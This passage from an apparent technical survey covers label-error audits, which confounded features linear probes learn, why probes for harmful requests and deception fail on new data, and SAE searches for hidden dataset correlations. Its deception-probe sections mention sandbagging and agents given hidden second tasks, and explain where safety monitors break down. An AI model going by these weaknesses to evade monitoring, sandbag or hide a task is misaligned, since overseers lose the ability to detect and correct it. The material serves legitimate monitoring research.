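| Qwen3-1.7B, NoisyAG-News | 37.4% | 6.3% | 0.775 | 0.727 | 0.838 |

The audit beat every other score computed from the final model in all nine settings, with an average AUC of 0.723. TracIn, which adds up the squared size of each example's gradient at several points during training, averaged 0.760, but it requires saved copies of the model from those points, which someone who receives only a finished model won't have. The audit's lead was smallest on Qwen3, the only recent language model in the test. The audit's average AUC was 0.68 on the two-class datasets and 0.76 on the others. This gap would be consistent with swapping labels adding nothing when there are two classes, but the datasets differ in other ways that might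 also explain it.

The share of labels flagged serves as the audit's estimate of the error rate, and on text it was usually far too low. The reason lies in two properties of the flags. Precision P is the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, and recall R is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags. If ρ is the true error rate, the share of all examples that are both wrong and flagged equals ρ × R, and it also equals the estimate × P. Therefore

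estimated error rate = ρ × R / P

In the first RoBERTa run on NoisyAG-News, the audit flagged about 44 of 5,000 labels, and about 40 of those were wrong, a precision of 0.909. But 1,870 labels were wrong in all, so recall was only 0.021. The short list of flagged texts is a good place to start reading, but the formula's estimate of the error rate, 0.9%, is far below the true rate of 37.4%.

Even when the audit estimates the rate of wrong labels accurately, many of its individual flags can be wrong. In one RoBERTa run on QQP, it estimated 39.2% when the true rate was 38.8%. Its precision was 0.709 and its recall 0.715, so it missed more than a quarter of the wrong labels and flagged about as many correct ones by mistake. In another run on the same data, it overestimated the rate at 46.7%. Li and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound for models that have fitted their wrong labels,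 but three of the five RoBERTa runs on QQP had not fitted theirs.

The audit is more accurate early in training. After one pass through the data, its estimates on the three datasets with flipped labels ranged from 40.2% to 46.8%, while the true rates were about 39% to 40%. A researcher who controls the training should therefore save an early copy of the model and examine it.

Li and colleagues compared their audit with confident learning only on images. Confident learning had an average AUC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the audit, a difference that could be due to chance. Confident learning estimated the error rate more accurately, but 15% of its flags were mistaken, compared with 6% of the audit's. It took about 23 minutes because it had to train four more networks, while the audit took 14 seconds.

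The type of error mattered more. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in a 100-class dataset to a similar class, the audit had an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.691 for confident learning. But on human labels for the same images, the audit caught only 28% of the errors between related classes, such as two kinds of tree, compared with 54% of those between unrelated classes.

### Probes on frozen models

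Training a probe doesn't change the language model, so wrong labels can't alter the activations. If the shop mislabels a complaint as "other", its activation vector stays the same, probably near those of similar complaints. The error can affect only the probe's weights. Fine-tuning on wrong labels changes the network's layers too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that the changes were mostly in layers that carry a lot of information about the task, which researchers would normally want to probe.

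The label-swap audit has little to offer for an ordinary probe. For logistic regression, the gradient with respect to the weights is

(p − y) x

where p is now the predicted probability that the label is 1. Dividing the absolute values by their sum cancels p − y and leaves |x| / Σ|x|, which depends only on the activations. The audit would therefore just compare each text's activations, without their signs, with the average for each class. One can compare the activations directly and keep the signs.

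Confident learning takes much less compute with a probe, because the language model processes each text only once and training four logistic regressions on the stored activations usually takes seconds. The out-of-sample predictions are still necessary, because a dense probe with a weak penalty can fit all 1,024 training labels and so reproduce every wrong one.

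## Which of two confounded features a probe learns

Correct labels can outweigh random errors, but they don't help when two features both match the label in every training text. If every complaint in the shop's data ended in an order number and no other message did, a probe could fit the data equally well by learning either order numbers or dissatisfaction. A 2026 study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured which of two such features a classifier learns. For linear probes, this depends mostly on how far each feature moves the model's activations. Lying and harmfulness move them very little, which may be one reason probes for deception and harmful requests often fail on new data.

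### Spanish code and English prose

Suppose someone wants a classifier that tells code from prose, but all their code is in Spanish and all their prose is in English.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, label Y |

Two rules fit the training texts, one based on the text's language and the other on whether it is code or prose. The rules give the test texts different labels, so the classifier's labels for those texts show which rule it learned. A language model fine-tuned on this data classified texts by language, grouping Spanish prose with Spanish code and English prose with English code.

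The Redwood researchers repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, refusals and lying. They could build the full grid for 663 pairs of features, and they trained on each pair twice, once on each diagonal, for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

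The paper compares three kinds of classifier. The first is the language model itself, with all its weights fine-tuned to produce the right letter after reading a passage and a question asking whether the passage belongs to category X or Y. The second, a mean-pooled probe, uses the average activation over the passage, without the question. The third, a decision-token probe, uses the activation at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

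### One strength for each feature

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers took the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), that the classifier gave to the label implied by A. They averaged these over the two groups of test texts. The result is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. They then looked for one strength s per feature such that

average log-odds for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

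This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game.

Suppose language has a strength of 9 and code has a strength of 4, so the predicted result is their difference, 5. A probe trained on Spanish texts labeled X and English texts labeled Y might give Spanish prose log-odds of 6 for X and English code log-odds of 4 for Y. The average is 5, as predicted, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the label that language implies. If lying has a strength of 1, we can predict without running those contests that language should beat it by 8 and code should beat it by 3.

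The researchers tested the model by estimating the strengths without one pair of features and then predicting the result for that pair.

| | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 74% |
| Winners predicted correctly | 96.5% | 92.4% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The ranking for probes was almost the same on four other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The ranking for fine-tuning varied more between models, and its correlation with the probe ranking was only 0.63. A feature's strength therefore depends on the training method, and a feature that is weak for probes may be stronger for fine-tuning.

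Fine-tuning also produced some results that a single strength per feature can't explain. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when fine-tuned to distinguish confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Such reversals almost never happened with probes.

### Why probes follow the larger difference in means

For probes, a feature's strength closely matched the distance between the mean activations of texts with and without it. This held even for odd features such as a random string of characters inserted once in a passage.

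A short calculation shows why. Suppose a passage's average activation is a fixed baseline plus one vector for each feature: +u for Spanish or −u for English, and +v for code or −v for prose. Relative to the baseline, the mean for Spanish code is u + v and the mean for English prose is −u − v. A linear probe with a strong penalty points roughly along the difference between the two class means, which is the direction of u + v. Its score for Spanish prose is therefore proportional to

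(u + v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The terms in u · v cancel. Whenever u is longer than v, the score is therefore positive and the probe groups Spanish prose with the Spanish training texts. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score for Spanish prose is 9 − 4 = 5, as in the example above. A feature's strength is then its squared length, up to a common scale.

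Real activations fit this only approximately, because features don't combine by simple addition. With a weaker penalty, what the probe learns also depends on the spread of the activations, so it can rely more on a small but consistent difference than on a larger, erratic one.

Ranking latents by difference in means applies much the same measure to one latent at a time. In a confounded dataset, the top latents should therefore tend to represent the feature that a dense probe would learn. In the Spanish example, latents for language would tend to rank above latents for code. AUC could not order them, since a perfect latent for either feature would have an AUC of 1 on the training texts. Ranking by difference in means is therefore useful for finding faults in a dataset, but a short list might contain only language latents and omit latents for the feature the label was meant to record.

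The two measures can also disagree. A feature spread evenly over 25 latents, each with a difference of 1, has the same total squared difference as a feature with one latent whose difference is 5, but the single latent would rank first. The rule's bias towards latents with large activations also matters. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that normalising the latents improved Kantamneni and colleagues' probes when they used fewer than 32 latents but was unnecessary for larger ones. Someone reading a list by hand will rarely get past 32 latents, so it may be worth ranking them both with and without normalisation.

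### Why safety features lose

The strongest features included language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters. Among the weakest were lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI. All of these except harmful advice ranked near the bottom at every layer. The pattern was similar on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, though harmfulness was stronger there.

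One possible reason is that the lies were too faint. A passage counted as lying if it contained a single clearly false claim, whereas the choice of language affects every word. To test this, the researchers intensified the losing features, for example by making every sentence of a passage an outrageous lie. This moved the mean-pooled probe towards the losing feature by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, while the other feature often won by 5 to 20, and it changed the winner in one contest out of 663. Fine-tuned models moved by about 3.7, enough to reverse many close contests.

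Naming the intended feature also affected some methods more than others. The researchers put an instruction before each passage, such as one to classify it by how many specific numbers it used and ignore everything else. Most fine-tuned models shifted towards the named feature, but the mean-pooled probe barely shifted. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on the activations on the passage itself.

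An instruction can improve a probe that reads the activations at a different position. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) put an instruction after the user's prompt and read the activation at the instruction's last token. They trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 13 benchmarks, leaving out one at a time for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the AUC by 3.8 points. Asking the model to classify the prompt as "A" or "B", without defining the letters, raised the AUC by 3.6 points, while asking it to read the message carefully had almost no effect. The results on Gemma-4-12B were similar, but Qwen3.5-9B gained little, perhaps because its probes were already close to the maximum AUC.

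Asking the model to classify helped David and Fomin's probes. Naming the classes barely changed the AUC, but it helped the probes catch more attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The AUC result agrees with Redwood's finding that naming a feature does little for a probe, though that finding concerns activations averaged over the passage.

People designed the Redwood study's experiments, but AI systems ran most of them. The author did not review the code in detail and relied instead on the write-ups, an automated reviewer and spot checks that the code reproduced the main numbers. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Their biggest concern was the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. The calculation above independently supports the main result about probes, but not the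 low ranking of lying and harmfulness, which depends on how well Claude wrote those passages.

### Surface cues in probes for harmful requests

Researchers often take harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so any difference in style between the collections also predicts the label. Wang and colleagues trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from one of two other datasets. They then tested the probes on new datasets, with harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven models, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts.

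The worst result was for a Gemma-3-27B probe whose harmful training prompts came from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset. The probe was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. On the new data, it flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Changing the threshold would not have solved this, because any threshold low enough to catch a HarmBench prompt would also have flagged more than a tenth of the Dolly prompts.

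The form of the prompts may explain the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca contains many instructions. A probe trained on the two could learn to classify questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then miss most HarmBench prompts, which are phrased as instructions. Counting the questions in the two training sets would show whether the probe could have used this shortcut.

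The probes also reacted to individual words. When Wang and colleagues tested them on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts as harmful. However, when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the language models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of each of four datasets. Thus the probes had learned something other than harmfulness from the activations.

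This can easily happen with Fomin's collection of malicious and benign prompts, which had 17 datasets after Fomin merged two similar ones. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising the dataset is enough to know the label of any prompt in those 11. A classifier trained on latents identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, a dense probe for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets for testing. Across four models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

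Using latents did not remove the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on latents had an AUC of 0.838 on left-out datasets, lower than the dense probe's. On Gemma-3-27B, though, latents did better than raw activations. Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. Performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that indicate an attack, so removing them also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

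### Deception probes on new data

A common way to train a deception probe is to give a model the same true statement after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person, and train the probe to tell the two cases apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such a probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Its average AUC was 0.689, but it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which pressure in the prompt leads the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right.

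Probes trained on part of each test dataset had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations there contained enough information to separate the labels. This doesn't prove that the activations contained a clear signal of deception, because the probes may have learned shortcuts specific to each dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the statements explained only 2.5%. When they used the test results to choose the best instructions for each test dataset, the average AUC was 0.797. The best single pair of instructions chosen on validation data reached only 0.721.

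Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that deception probes confuse with truth. They had three models answer factual questions, first as a normal assistant and then as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther. After manual checking, they had 8,916 answers. At first, a probe could get every label right from the system prompt alone, because only the false answers followed a character prompt. They therefore made a second version of the dataset in which both the true and the false answer followed the same character prompt.

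Another test used answers that were either correct or followed the instructions, but not both. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

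| Training data | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same statement after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after such instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with an incentive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
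| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the instruction revealed the label, and they did worse than guessing when both answers followed the same prompt. Scores for the probes trained on true and false replies to the same prompt hardly changed. One exception was another probe based on honest and untruthful instructions. It was fitted differently, and its score fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

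The first five probes failed the obedience test. When a user asks for a fact, a false answer usually disobeys the request, so ordinary training data does little to separate truth from obedience. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an instruction to always answer "No", so that the true answer was disobedient.

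Their probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to remove that confusion. The 0.976 score is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. But other confounded features probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet its AUC was 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

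Reading examples can help separate features that generalise from those that don't, even without an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-play scenarios. They split the activations into 100 principal components and had a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples on each component, then rate how well the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. They retrained the probe on the 19 components with the best ratings. The AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. This is an early result from one model and one training dataset.

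### Separating the features in the training data

The most direct remedy is to add the missing combinations, which in the shop's data are complaints without order numbers and other messages with order numbers. The Redwood researchers found that the number of these counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set. They also tried adding one whole missing group, such as English code labelled as code, and testing on the other missing group. Classifiers got that other group right in 69% of cases, but usually failed when the two strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying, so a dataset for these behaviours should include every combination.

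In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in much of a dataset of 163,016 conversations. They took conversations containing either a true or a false answer, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. The label records whether the added reply is false.

| First answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | False |
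| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

Neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself. A linear probe also can't predict it by adding up a signal for each. If the four combinations of answer and reply are drawn as the corners of a square, opposite corners share a label, and no straight line can separate the two labels. The probe can succeed only if the model has represented whether the reply fits the answer.

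Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for text length and the number of messages. Where they had models produce lies, they added replies that the models had not written, so that a probe could not use whether the model wrote a reply as a shortcut. They compared the labels with Claude Fable 5's judgments and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong.

For each new conversation, they asked the follow-up question, scored the conversation once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and used the difference. If the conversation's style raises both scores equally, the difference doesn't change.

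The researchers tested the probes on AI agents, some of which were told to carry out a hidden second task. The best probes had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agents' actions. Deception probes can therefore work on data very different from their training set. It's unclear how much the dataset's design contributed, because the researchers also used far more data than usual and probes that combined several layers and many tokens. Adding training data improved the results.

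Generated text can introduce a new confounded feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. The researchers suspect that the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style, which would have predicted the label because the model had written only spam. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other, which could have had the same effect. Having the same model write both classes would make its general style less informative, though different instructions for each class could still create differences that predict the label.

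In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to limit such traces by using matched pairs of examples. To build a dataset about ambition, they took short extracts from public-domain books and had GPT-4o write two new texts from each, with the same sentence structure, one expressing ambition and one not. GPT-4o then relabeled every text using a separate prompt, which the researchers revised until the labels matched human annotators' labels on more than 90% of at least 360 texts. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, so each sentence structure appears equally often in both classes.

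Pairs of texts with the same structure can still differ in their words. In one pair, the ambitious speaker aims for a million followers and announces it "confidently", while the other speaker needs followers to see a post and says so "with certainty". Words such as "aim" and "million" could therefore be more common in the ambitious texts. Some of this difference is part of what ambition means, but a classifier trained only on word counts would show how well a probe could separate the texts without representing ambition.

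## Searching a corpus for unexpected correlations

Adding missing combinations to a dataset removes only the correlations that somebody has already noticed. Jiang and colleagues use latents to look for unnoticed ones, including correlations between two properties of the texts, neither of which is a label. Their method lists pairs of latents that occur together unusually often, and a person then reads the list.

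### From texts to pairs of latents

The method uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only as a reader. It processes texts that people or other models wrote, and one of Goodfire's SAEs turns its activations at layer 50 into 65,536 latents. The search then has five steps:

1. For each text, take each latent's maximum over all the tokens. This gives one vector per text.
2. Replace each entry with 1 if the latent fired anywhere in the text and 0 if it didn't.
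3. Have a language model discard latents whose descriptions concern only generic grammar or formatting.
4. For each pair of remaining latents, measure how much more often they occur in the same text than chance would predict.
5. Drop the pairs with similar descriptions, according to a text-embedding model. Texts that mention dogs often mention pets, but nobody needs a search to learn that.

The measure in step 4 is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two latents A and B it equals

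NPMI = ln[P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B))] / −ln P(A, B)

where P(A, B) is the share of texts in which both fire. The value is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they never occur apart. It approaches −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose that in a corpus of 1,000 texts, 10 are in Croatian, 12 contain emojis, and all 10 Croatian texts contain emojis. Then P(A, B) is 0.01, about 83 times the 0.00012 expected by chance. The NPMI is ln 83 / −ln 0.01, or about 0.96. The table compares this with two other cases.

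| Texts with property A | Texts with property B | Texts with both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in Croatian | 12 with emojis | 10 | 0.96 |
| 10 in Croatian | 100 with emojis | 10 | 0.50 |
| 200 about sport | 200 with a quotation | 40 | 0 |

In the second row, every Croatian text still has emojis, but so do 90 other texts, and the NPMI falls by almost half. Jiang and colleagues kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the experiment, so they would have missed this pair. A model trained on the corpus could still learn to add emojis whenever it writes Croatian. The share of Croatian texts with emojis is 100% in both rows, so it makes sense to check such shares too.

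Very rare latents cause the opposite problem. If 10,000 unrelated latents each fired on exactly two of the 1,000 texts, about 100 pairs of them would fire on the same two texts by chance, and each pair would have an NPMI of 1. If each latent fired on three texts, we would expect fewer than one such pair. Leaving out the rarest latents, as Jiang and colleagues do, removes most coincidences. The remaining pairs are mostly real correlations, though many are uninteresting.

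### Planted correlations

To test the search, Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 from the Pile. They used three kinds of text: Croatian with many emojis, explanations of baseball rules full of slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The first two kinds each contain one correlation, and the last contains two, between economics and an academic tone and between economics and conservatism. The search recovered all four correlations.

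For comparison, they gave the texts to a language model and asked it for up to ten correlations between meaningfully different features, "even if small". They shuffled the corpus ten times, and whether the model found a planted correlation depended on the order of the texts.

They also ran a larger version with 10,000 texts, split into ten batches of 1,000 for the language model. The table gives the number of batches in which the model's output included each correlation.

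| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The search with latents also recovered the planted correlations in the larger corpus. But the comparison favours the search in two ways. At the lowest rate, each batch has only about two planted texts, which is very little evidence of a pattern, while the search counts all 20 in the corpus at once. And combining the model's lists from all ten batches would have given every planted correlation at the two higher rates, among at most 100 suggestions.

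Jiang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. They counted a pair of latents as relevant if the descriptions contained certain keywords, so a latent for Russian paired with one for emojis counted as finding the Croatian texts. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to notice the pair in the list and read the texts it came from. In a blind test, the people reading the list wouldn't know what the researchers had planted.

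### Internet comments and the Pile

The next test used 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a dataset of internet comments labeled for toxicity, and 5,000 texts from the Pile. In the comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion. A toxicity classifier trained on these comments could therefore learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity.

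In the Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred together with latents for software, and latents for biography occurred with latents for lists of categories. When Jiang and colleagues read the texts, they found Stack Exchange-style discussions and Wikipedia articles with category tags. Both sites are major sources for the Pile, so these correlations reflected part of the dataset's makeup.

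To verify the pairs, they wrote new descriptions of the latents, had a language model judge whether each description fit each of 1,000 texts, and recomputed the NPMI from those judgments. The recomputed NPMI was generally higher for pairs from the search than for pairs that a language model suggested directly, pairs from a topic model (a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together), and random pairs of latents.

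The random pairs are a useful control because they show that a high NPMI between latents usually reflects a real correlation between the properties described. The comparison with the language model is harder to interpret because the search had already discarded every pair with an NPMI below 0.6, while the model's suggestions were accepted without any counting. A fairer comparison would measure the correlations the model suggests on part of the data, keep the strongest, and verify those on the rest.

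Asking directly also worked better on the Pile than the overall comparison suggests. Several of the model's suggestions matched the Stack Exchange pattern of programming paired with a question-and-answer format, and one of these had a verified NPMI of 0.84. Asking directly did less well on CivilComments, where the suggestion closest to the main finding paired criticism of Donald Trump with informal or derogatory language and had an NPMI of 0.48. Another paired complaints about "fake news" with Russian interference in elections and had an NPMI of 0.

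### "I hope it is correct"

The most complete case concerns Tulu-3, an open language model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with model answers. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of these training examples, made separate vectors for each prompt and its response, and looked for latents in the prompts that occurred together with latents in the responses.

Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts were correlated with latents for "hope" in the responses. The correlation came from maths problems whose answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". The language model had not found this correlation when asked directly. According to the Tulu-3 paper, the developers had told the model that generated these answers to use this format, but Jiang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the developers had wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

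To find out what distinguished these prompts, the researchers compared different parts of the dataset and identified five candidate features. They then wrote new problems that varied these features independently. The problems were about maths or coding, with or without LaTeX. They had several numbered parts, one part, or one part with information in a list. Some involved a character, named or unnamed, and others had no story.

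Tulu-3 had learned to write the sentence, and did so more often for problems with several parts and a character than for problems with one part and no character. It even wrote the sentence for some coding problems of the first kind, although the original correlation was with mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never wrote it.

This goes further than most of the earlier cases because the researchers found a pattern in the data and then showed that a model trained on that data had learned it. They also used new prompts that varied the features independently, which separated features that occurred together in the training data, as the Redwood researchers' missing combinations did. Retraining Tulu-3 without the sentence would confirm the cause, but the evidence is already strong because this exact sentence is unlikely to have come from anywhere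 else.

Simply counting phrases would have found half of this. A list of the most common five-word phrases in the responses would probably have included "I hope it is correct", and searching for it would have led to the maths problems. Counting words in the prompts would have helped less with the other half, because characters have different names and problems with several parts are worded differently. Latents were more useful there, though a language model might have found the same patterns if asked to compare prompts whose responses contained the phrase with prompts whose responses didn't.

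### When one of the two variables is the label

The same method works when a label replaces one of the latents. In the shop's data, 500 messages end in an order number, 500 have the label "complaint", and 480 have both, which gives an NPMI of 0.89. Weaker faults would be easy to miss. The formatting latent in the earlier invented example fired on 30 of 500 harmful prompts and 90 of 500 harmless ones, but its NPMI with "harmless" is only 0.17.

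Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs that can use weak predictors like this one. It has three steps:

1. Convert each text into a single vector with a text-embedding model, and train an SAE on these vectors.
2. Fit a regression with an L1 penalty that predicts the label from the latents, and adjust the penalty until exactly the desired number of latents have non-zero weights.
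3. Have a language model describe each of these latents from texts on which it is strongly and weakly active.

The regression fits all the latents together, so it tends to leave out the near-duplicates that can fill a shortlist based on difference in means. But if order numbers and dissatisfaction predicted the label equally well and nearly always occurred together, the regression might keep only one of them, and the one it dropped could be the fault.

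Each description is a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks". What matters is whether the description itself predicts the label, which depends on how well it fits the latent. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the difference. Let S be the gap between the average label of texts with a property and that of texts without it, where labels lie between 0 and 1. Then

|S for the description − S for the latent| ≤ (1 − m) / q

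Here m is the smaller of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description. At least a share q of all texts don't fit the description, and at least a share q don't activate the latent.

For example, a latent that fires on exactly the shop's 500 messages with order numbers has an S of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. If both shares in m are 95% and the description fits half of the messages, the bound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the description has an S of at least 0.82. If both shares are 60%, the bound is 0.8, so the description's S could be as low as 0.12. The full-stop latent that GPT-4o described as "statistical or numerical data" is probably an extreme case of such a poor match between latent and description.

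Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on predicting the party of speakers in the US Congress, the star ratings of restaurants, and which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on held-out data, while none of three other methods produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. If none of the 60 reflected a real correlation, about three would still be significant at the usual 5% level.

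Most of these hypotheses describe reasonable correlations rather than faults in the dataset. For example, a diner who plans to return probably liked the restaurant, so it makes sense that a plan to return predicts a high rating.

A follow-up, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), adds known properties of the texts to the regression in step 2, so that a researcher can set aside a pattern they already know and search for others. For example, the shop could control for whether a message came through the web form or by email. Nearly all form messages end in an order number, so order numbers would no longer help much in predicting the label, but dissatisfaction still would.

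Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) also use these results to argue, in *Position*, that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, though they may be less effective for acting on known ones, such as classifying texts by a given label. This difference would explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents didn't improve accuracy, even though they exposed faults in the datasets. *Position* also cites the result that HypotheSAEs works better than choosing features directly from the text embeddings. But like Bricken and colleagues' comparison with single dimensions, this doesn't show that latents are better than a dense probe's full ranking.

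Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues is less favourable to latents. They compared groups of texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres or chatbot answers in different tones. They took the five latents whose frequency differed most between the groups, and GPT-5 scored how well the closest of the five descriptions matched the known difference. The latents averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking GPT-5 directly for the main difference scored 0.90 on genres and 0.78 on tones. The scoring favoured the latents, because the direct method produced only one sentence to score.

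### What the search can miss

A search over all pairs produces far more candidates than anyone can read. The SAE has 61,521 latents with descriptions, which form about 1.9 billion pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, unrelated pairs alone would give about 95 million significant results. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that methods that generate many hypotheses need statistical tests designed for that. A much stricter threshold would remove these false positives, but it would leave all the real but uninteresting correlations.

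The filters that shorten the list rely on the latents' descriptions, which can mislead. An obvious pair may look surprising if wrong descriptions make its latents seem unrelated. Even with accurate descriptions, a filter can discard a real fault, because some faults involve properties with similar meanings. For example, it might drop the pairing of a latent for questions containing "why" with one for questions about causes. The filter for generic formatting could also remove latents for full stops and question marks, although such latents exposed two of the faults in earlier cases. It would have kept latent 105150 only because GPT-4o described that latent wrongly.

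The search also can't find a property for which the SAE has no latent. About 4,000 of the 65,536 latents had no description, which Jiang and colleagues think may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. That is a serious gap for anyone checking a dataset of harmful prompts. Goodfire trained the SAE on chatbot conversations, so it may also have fewer latents for other kinds of text. Another problem is feature absorption, where a latent for a broad property sometimes fails to fire where a narrower one does. If a latent for Slavic languages didn't fire on Croatian because a separate latent covered it, the count for Slavic languages with emojis would be too low.

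Cost was one reason to prefer latents. When Jiang and colleagues compared the answers of different chatbots, asking a language model directly used two to eight times as many tokens as using latents, partly because the model had to reread the answers for each comparison. But they mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, which read up to 1,000 texts at once and had to find correlations without counting anything. A current model working as an agent could suggest properties from a sample, write code or use a cheaper model to mark them in every text, and compute the same NPMI. Repeating the planted test with such an agent would show whether latents still reveal correlations that the agent misses.

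## Gender in occupation biographies

Adding texts with the missing combinations of features can stop a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation, but such texts may not exist. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead removed the latents that they judged irrelevant to the classifier's task. This worked well on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using a language model to judge the latents, but it barely helped, apparently because relevant latents can also fail on new data.

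### Professors and nurses

Bias in Bios is a dataset of professional biographies, each labelled with the person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues used only the biographies of professors and nurses. In their training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every label right from gender alone. Their test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

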